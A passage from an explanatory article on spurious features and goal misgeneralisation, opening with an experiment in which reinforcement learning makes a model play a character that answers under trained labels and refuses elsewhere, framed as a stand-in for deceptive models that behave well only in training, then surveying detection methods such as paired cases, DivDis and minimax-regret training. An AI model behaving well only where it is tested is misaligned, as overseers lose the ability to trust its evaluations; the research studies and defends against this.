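| Bob | Refuses | Answers correctly |

The researchers first trained the model to imitate both characters equally, using 1,500 example replies to 375 questions. Each reply began with the character's name, so they could see which one the model was playing. The model played each character about half the time and got 40% of the questions right under either name.

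Then they used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, rewarding each correct answer. The model came to play Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose to 63%, and its accuracy on B fell to zero. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. Since the questions were identical under both labels, the model had not lost the ability to answer them. The researchers expected accuracy on A to double because Alice appeared twice as often. They attribute the smaller rise to testing the model only on its most likely reply. In a preliminary check that sampled replies at random, accuracy doubled from 30% to 60%.

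A simplified calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the model is a mixture of fixed characters, or "conditional policies", and plays character $i$ with probability $w_i$. Let $r_i$ be that character's average reward in training and $\bar{r} = \sum_i w_i r_i$ the average for the whole mixture. If each probability depends on an adjustable score $\eta_i$ through $w_i = e^{\eta_i} / \sum_j e^{\eta_j}$, reinforcement learning changes the scores at the rate

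$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

Characters with above-average rewards gain share, and in the end only those with the highest reward remain. The formula doesn't depend on what they do outside the training questions.

The formula also shows what happens when two characters tie for the highest reward. Suppose the model starts with a 30% chance of playing a character that behaves well everywhere, a 40% chance of playing one that behaves well only in training, and a 30% chance of playing one that behaves badly everywhere. The first two earn the same reward, but their scores rise in proportion to $w_i$, so the lead of the one that started at 40% grows. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that whenever some other character earns less, training strengthens the model's initial preference between the tied characters.

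The main result held for three other models, one with 27 billion parameters, and when A and B were two real question sets instead of artificial labels. In another version, where the characters had no names and differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese, the untrained side got much worse but didn't always fall to zero. The researchers had difficulty combining several of these more realistic features in one experiment.

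The experiments show that a model can get better in training and worse elsewhere without losing any ability. They can't show how often this happens in ordinary models, because the researchers built in the conditional behaviour themselves. The researchers also included no character that answered under every label, so selection among the existing characters could not produce a model that worked everywhere. Barzdukas and colleagues had deceptive models in mind, but their experiments reproduce only the outward behaviour, which doesn't require planning or deception and could also come from an accidental proxy.

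In a larger version with six labels and 20 characters, each character answered under three labels and refused under the others. After training on A, D and F, the model was right about 60% of the time under those labels and never under B, C or E. A developer with all six kinds of question would notice the failure by testing on B. It stays hidden only if no test includes a situation in which the model refuses.

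Dates are a natural example, because nobody can test a system on data from the future. In the last experiment, the labels were the years 2024 to 2027. Each of the three characters answered questions up to its own cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. At first, the model mostly played the character with the 2024 cutoff. After training on 2025, it played the 2025 character most often, at 81%, and after training on 2026, it played the 2026 character 96% of the time. After each round, the model could answer questions from the year it had just trained on, but its accuracy on 2027 remained zero.

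This is a problem for a proposed safeguard called online training, in which developers keep updating a model on recent tasks from real use. Which year they hold out also matters. A model trained on 2025 questions could still answer those from 2024, so testing on 2024 would not have revealed the refusals, but training only on questions up to 2024 and testing on 2025 would have.

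## How can a shared feature be found or broken?

A leave-group-out test cannot reveal a spurious feature that works equally well in every group, so developers have to look for it in other ways. They can check whether a model succeeds without information it should need, or whether its answer changes when a decisive fact changes. They can compare how each feature relates to the answer across groups. They can also train a model to keep several possible rules rather than settle on one, or search for training situations where relying on the spurious feature fails.

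### Remove what the intended rule needs

A partial-input baseline is a model trained on examples with an essential part missing. If it still does well, something in the remaining part gives the answer away. Combined with a leave-group-out test, the method can reveal a shared cue:

1. Decide which part of the input nobody could do the task without.
2. Remove that part from every example in every group.
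3. Train a model on all the groups but one, test it on the group left out, and repeat for each group.
4. Compare each score with the score from always giving the most common answer.

The company with the forged invoices would delete the supplier, tax number and bank account from each invoice, then train a model on what is left. If one tool made all the forgeries, this model would score 100% in every held-out country because the font is still there. The full classifier also scores 100%, but the same score from this model is a warning sign because no legitimate rule could achieve it without the deleted fields. A low score in some countries would instead point to a group-specific shortcut. The hypothesis-only classifiers for sentence pairs and the drug-screening networks without a protein were baselines of this kind.

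In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) built 300 test cases for AI agents that handle customers' requests under a written company policy. Each case has a policy, a list of tools, notes on the conversation so far and a request. The agent must choose one of seven actions, such as answering, using a tool, asking for a missing fact or refusing. To look for shortcuts, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the words of the request alone, the policy alone, or both. They call these classifiers lexical probes, although they don't use a model's activations.

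The cases fall into seven sets, called layers, each with an accuracy ceiling that the simple classifiers were not supposed to exceed. They stayed below it in five layers. In the layer with requests in dialect, a classifier given only the request reached 73.3% accuracy, against a ceiling of 41.7%. In the layer with missing information, it reached 53.3% against 51.7%. The two layers together have only 60 cases, so the second excess is less than one case. These shortcuts are specific to particular layers. To look for a cue that all seven share, one would train the classifier on six layers and test it on the seventh.

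Han and colleagues later had two other language models write new text for the same scenarios. The shortcut in the missing-information layer disappeared, but the one in the dialect layer grew stronger, where either the policy or the request alone was now enough to get every case right. Developers should therefore rerun the baselines whenever they change the text. The new wording may not be the only reason the shortcuts changed, because 52 of the 300 scenarios failed the quality checks and dropped out of the new version.

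A partial-input baseline can miss a cue in the removed part or in the relation between the two parts. The hypothesis-only classifiers, for instance, could not have detected the word-overlap shortcut, because it involves both sentences. A simple classifier may also be too weak to learn a cue that a large network would. As with the sentence-pair models, a high score doesn't show that the full model uses the shortcut.

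### Change one condition at a time

Paired cases test the model itself. Han and colleagues included 30 pairs in which the two cases differ in one underlying condition and require different actions. In one pair, a customer asks how a life insurance claim is progressing, and the text differs only in what the notes include about the claim's status. In the first case, the notes don't give the status, so the agent should use a tool to look it up. In the second, the notes show that a document review is in progress, so the agent should answer directly.

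An agent that ignores the changed line will choose the same action in both cases and get one wrong. So an agent can't get both right by relying on a cue they share, however well that cue works in the rest of the benchmark. A small program derived the right action for each case from a list of facts, such as whether a tool is needed. Language models then wrote the text without seeing that action.

The table shows results for a Korean business assistant with 27 billion parameters, which gave its decision as a single letter:

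| | All 300 cases | Both cases right, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning first | 70.7% | 36.7% |
| With reasoning first | 88.0% | 80.0% |

If the assistant without reasoning had been right 70.7% of the time on each paired case independently, it would have got both right in 50% of pairs. The lower figure is consistent with the assistant relying partly on features that the paired cases share. But 30 pairs are too few to be sure, and the paired cases may be harder than the rest.

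The benchmark also has 15 pairs that differ only in dialect and require the same action, which test whether an agent ignores an irrelevant difference. All 15 are in the dialect layer, where a shortcut exists, so an agent could use it to pass.

Training on paired cases can also help break a shortcut. Han and colleagues added training pairs for three kinds of decision and compared the result with adding the same amount of ordinary training data. Accuracy rose by 17.5 points on choosing between answering and using a tool, and by 20.0 points on choosing between using a tool and asking for confirmation. It rose by only 2.2 points on cases with missing information, where the model trained on ordinary data already scored 80%.

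The researchers included no pairs for a fourth decision, whether to refuse a request or pass it to a human. Accuracy on that decision rose by 4.4 points (95% interval −3.7 to 12.6), which is not clear evidence that the benefit carried over. The gains on the other decisions may not come entirely from the pairing, because the added pairs required a single tool call 3.4 times as often as the ordinary data did. Whoever writes the pairs must choose which conditions to change, and this experiment gives little reason to expect improvement on the rest.

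### Compare correlations across groups

If the data already list features separately, developers can check how stable each one is. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* suggests calculating each feature's correlation with the answer in every group and subtracting the lowest value from the highest:

$$v_j = \max_g \rho_{j,g} - \min_g \rho_{j,g}$$

Here $\rho_{j,g}$ is the correlation between feature $j$ and the answer in group $g$. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so the range $v_j$ lies between 0 and 2. A wide range suggests a group-specific shortcut.

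The earlier example with three hospitals, where the link between severity and drug dose varied but the link between severity and length of stay did not, shows what the check can and can't find. With unlimited data, the correlations are:

| Feature | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factor (genuine) | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 |
| Dose (group-specific shortcut) | 0.943 | 0 | −0.943 | 1.886 |
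| Length of stay (shared spurious feature) | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0 |

The check identifies the dose immediately, but it shows the same range for the risk factor and the length of stay. A developer who chose features for their strong and stable correlations would even rank length of stay first.

A genuine feature can also have a range above zero. If patients in the second hospital varied twice as much in their risk factor, its correlation with severity there would rise to 0.894, even though risk leads to illness in the same way. Chance also adds variation, so with 100 patients per hospital, the risk factor's range would typically be around 0.08 even if the hospitals were identical.

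For images, the paper applies the check to the features learned by an ordinarily trained network and uses the median of their ranges to measure group diversity. On coloured digits, the median was 0.12 when colour had the same link to the label in every group and 0.45 when the link varied strongly. The paper recommends that developers who find a low median look for more varied groups before collecting more examples from similar ones.

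A low median can also mean that the network has stopped using a spurious feature. When the researchers trained a network on the coloured digits with invariant risk minimisation, the median fell from 0.040 to 0.011 during training, while accuracy on the worst group rose from 71% to 84%. They attributed this to the network suppressing colour. The median alone therefore doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the groups share a spurious feature.

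### Keep several rules and ask which is right

Ordinary training produces one rule, even when several fit the data equally well. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes learning several rules and choosing between them afterwards. The method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and unlabelled examples from the situations where the model will be used.

Suppose every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One rule could go by the animal and another by the background. DivDis tries to learn both as follows:

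1. Build a network with a shared body and two or more "heads", each of which makes its own prediction.
2. Train every head to label the training photographs correctly.
3. At the same time, train the heads to make statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled photographs.
4. Find the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
5. Keep the head that agrees best with those labels.

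Training minimises the sum

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D(f_i)$$

where $L(f_i)$ is the error of head $i$ on the labelled data. $I(f_i; f_j)$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. The optional term $D(f_i)$ grows when a head uses the labels in unexpected proportions, for example by calling every unlabelled animal a cow. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance.

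It would be simpler to reward disagreement, but a head could then just reverse the other head's answers on the unlabelled photographs. Mutual information avoids this. If the unlabelled photographs show equal numbers of cows and camels, half of each on grass and half on sand, the values are:

| Two heads | Photographs on which they agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both go by the animal | 100% | 1 bit |
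| One goes by the animal, the other reverses its answers | 0% | 1 bit |
| One goes by the animal, the other by the background | 50% | 0 bits |

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the Waterbirds dataset after removing every training image of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so the background predicted the training labels perfectly. DivDis, with two heads and 16 labels from a person, reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group. Two separately trained networks reached 34.8% together, and using labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background.

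A person can sometimes choose between heads without labelling new data. In another test, each example paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck, and either the digit or the vehicle was enough to predict the training label. A heat map of the regions that influenced each head showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Anyone who knew the task was about vehicles could then pick the right head from the heat maps for a single training example.

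The unlabelled data must include examples that have one feature without the other. For the altered Waterbirds task, the researchers used the original validation images, which still included waterbirds on land. If every unlabelled cow had stood on grass too, the animal and background rules would have agreed on every image, and a person would have had no disagreements to settle.

DivDis can also miss the intended rule. In a task where each example combined four small pictures, each of which predicted the label, a four-head version reached 99.4% accuracy on the easiest picture. On the hardest, it reached 53.4%, where guessing would have given 50% and the best possible result was 68.7%. If the intended rule is the hardest to learn, all the heads may learn proxies instead.

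Results were also weak on CelebA, where the spurious link was strong but not perfect. DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group, while JTT, which retrains a network with extra weight on its earlier mistakes, scored 81.1%. But JTT needed labelled groups to choose its training settings. When settings were chosen by average accuracy instead, JTT's score fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

### Keep several goals in CoinRun

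An algorithm called ACE, short for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", applied a similar idea to CoinRun. ACE is meant to work out how a goal from training should extend to new situations. After the usual training with the coin at the right-hand end, the agent explored levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward.

According to the developers, ACE used these unrewarded levels to separate two possible goals, going right and getting the coin. The agent could then pursue both, which they call the prudent policy. Alternatively, ACE could show a person two images, each of a situation that one of the goals would reward highly, and the person could settle which goal was right by choosing one image.

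The developers compared the agents with a baseline that only moved and jumped to the right at random. The standard agent collected the coin somewhat more often than this baseline. The prudent agent's lead over the baseline was twice as large, and the lead of the agent that used a person's answer was more than four times as large. The standard agent's lead was small, so even twice that lead may be modest.

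These are the developers' own results, and they don't explain in their announcement how ACE arrives at the two goals. In a second demonstration, every smiling face had a red bar underneath and every frowning face had a blue one. The developers say ACE separated expression from colour. One reader asked how they could know that ACE was choosing between these two rules. This matters because a person's answer helps only if one of the options is the intended goal.

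Another reader argued that an AI able to do scientific research would notice by itself that two goals fit its past rewards, and would experiment or ask someone. It might well notice, but if training has already made it pursue one of the goals, it may have no reason to care which one its designers meant.

### Search for levels where the agent falls short

If developers can generate new training situations, they can look for those in which the proxy goal fails. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this by measuring the agent's regret, the gap between the reward it gets in a level and the best reward possible there:

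$$G(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level, $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions), and $V$ is the average reward for the intended goal.

Take a version of the earlier cheese maze in which the mouse always goes to the top left corner, where the cheese usually is. In simplified form, with a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese:

| Level | Best possible reward | Reward for going to the corner | Regret |
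|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese behind a solid wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is high only in levels where the mouse could have done better. Searching for low rewards would also turn up mazes that no mouse could solve, and the agent learns nothing from these.

Standard training raises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of them, the mouse that always goes to the corner still averages about 0.99. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average could therefore produce this mouse. The paper proves a general version of this result for "distinguishing" levels, where an agent pursuing the proxy goal can lose a substantial part of the intended reward. If these levels' share of training is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy within that shortfall pursues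 the proxy goal perfectly and does badly in deployment. Training could produce such a policy, but the proof doesn't establish that it will.

Minimax-regret training adds an adversary, a program that selects the levels with the highest regret. The agent trains to minimize its regret on the worst mix of levels the adversary can find. A mouse that ignores the cheese has its highest regret where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary selects those levels even if they were originally rare.

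The paper proves that, with this kind of training, if the agent's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its average reward in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels there. The minimum is zero because an ideal agent that can see the whole level could have zero regret everywhere. The trained agent's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix the adversary could choose, including the deployment mix.

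The guarantee assumes that the generator can produce the deployment levels and that the reward is correct even in unusual ones. If the adversary finds levels with less than the highest regret, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the shortfall. If the agent sees only part of the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee has to account for that regret.

### Results in the grid worlds

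The researchers compared this approach with domain randomisation, the standard method of drawing levels from a fixed mix. They built three games on small grids: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the mix from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

With domain randomisation, agents in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests kept pursuing the proxy goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. For the cheese on a dish, about 1% was enough to stop this. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

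One regret-based method stores the levels with the highest regret and trains on them again. Another, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the corner maze, every version of both methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL worked in all three games even at 0.001%, provided a separate program calculated the best possible reward for each level.

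Developers usually don't have such a program. They can instead use the highest reward the agent has ever achieved in the level, but with this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely achieves a high reward by luck. If it has always wasted time on useless keys, its best result may be poor too, and its estimated regret will look small.

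None of these methods can select a level that the generator never produces. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so it could not find any if the original mix contained none. When ACCEL could make changes that created such levels, it prevented goal misgeneralisation even if the original mix had none. In CoinRun, searching levels from the original generator would not expose an agent that always runs to the right, because the coin is always at the end.

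Nobody has to suspect the coin's position in particular, as long as the generator can change it. The paper suggests the approach could improve as AI systems do, because a more capable adversary would be better at finding or creating rare levels. But someone still has to make sure the reward is correct in those levels.

### What has to come from outside the groups

Finding or breaking a shared feature takes something that the labelled groups don't supply, whether a suspicion about the feature, new data in which it varies, or a person who can settle the ambiguity. Most of the methods need more than one of these. The invoice company would have to supply the following:

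| Method | What the company must add |
|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline | Knowledge of which parts of an invoice show that it is forged |
| Paired cases | Invoices that differ only in, say, the bank account, with correct labels |
| Correlation ranges | A suspicion of the font, so that someone records it as a feature, and forgeries from another tool in at least one country |
| DivDis | Unlabelled invoices in which the font and forgery come apart, and someone to check a few of them |
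| Minimax-regret training | A generator that can vary the font independently of forgery and label the results correctly |

The partial-input baseline is the easiest to try because it needs no new invoices. It would show that some cue revealed which invoices were forged, but the company would still have to find out that the cue was the font.
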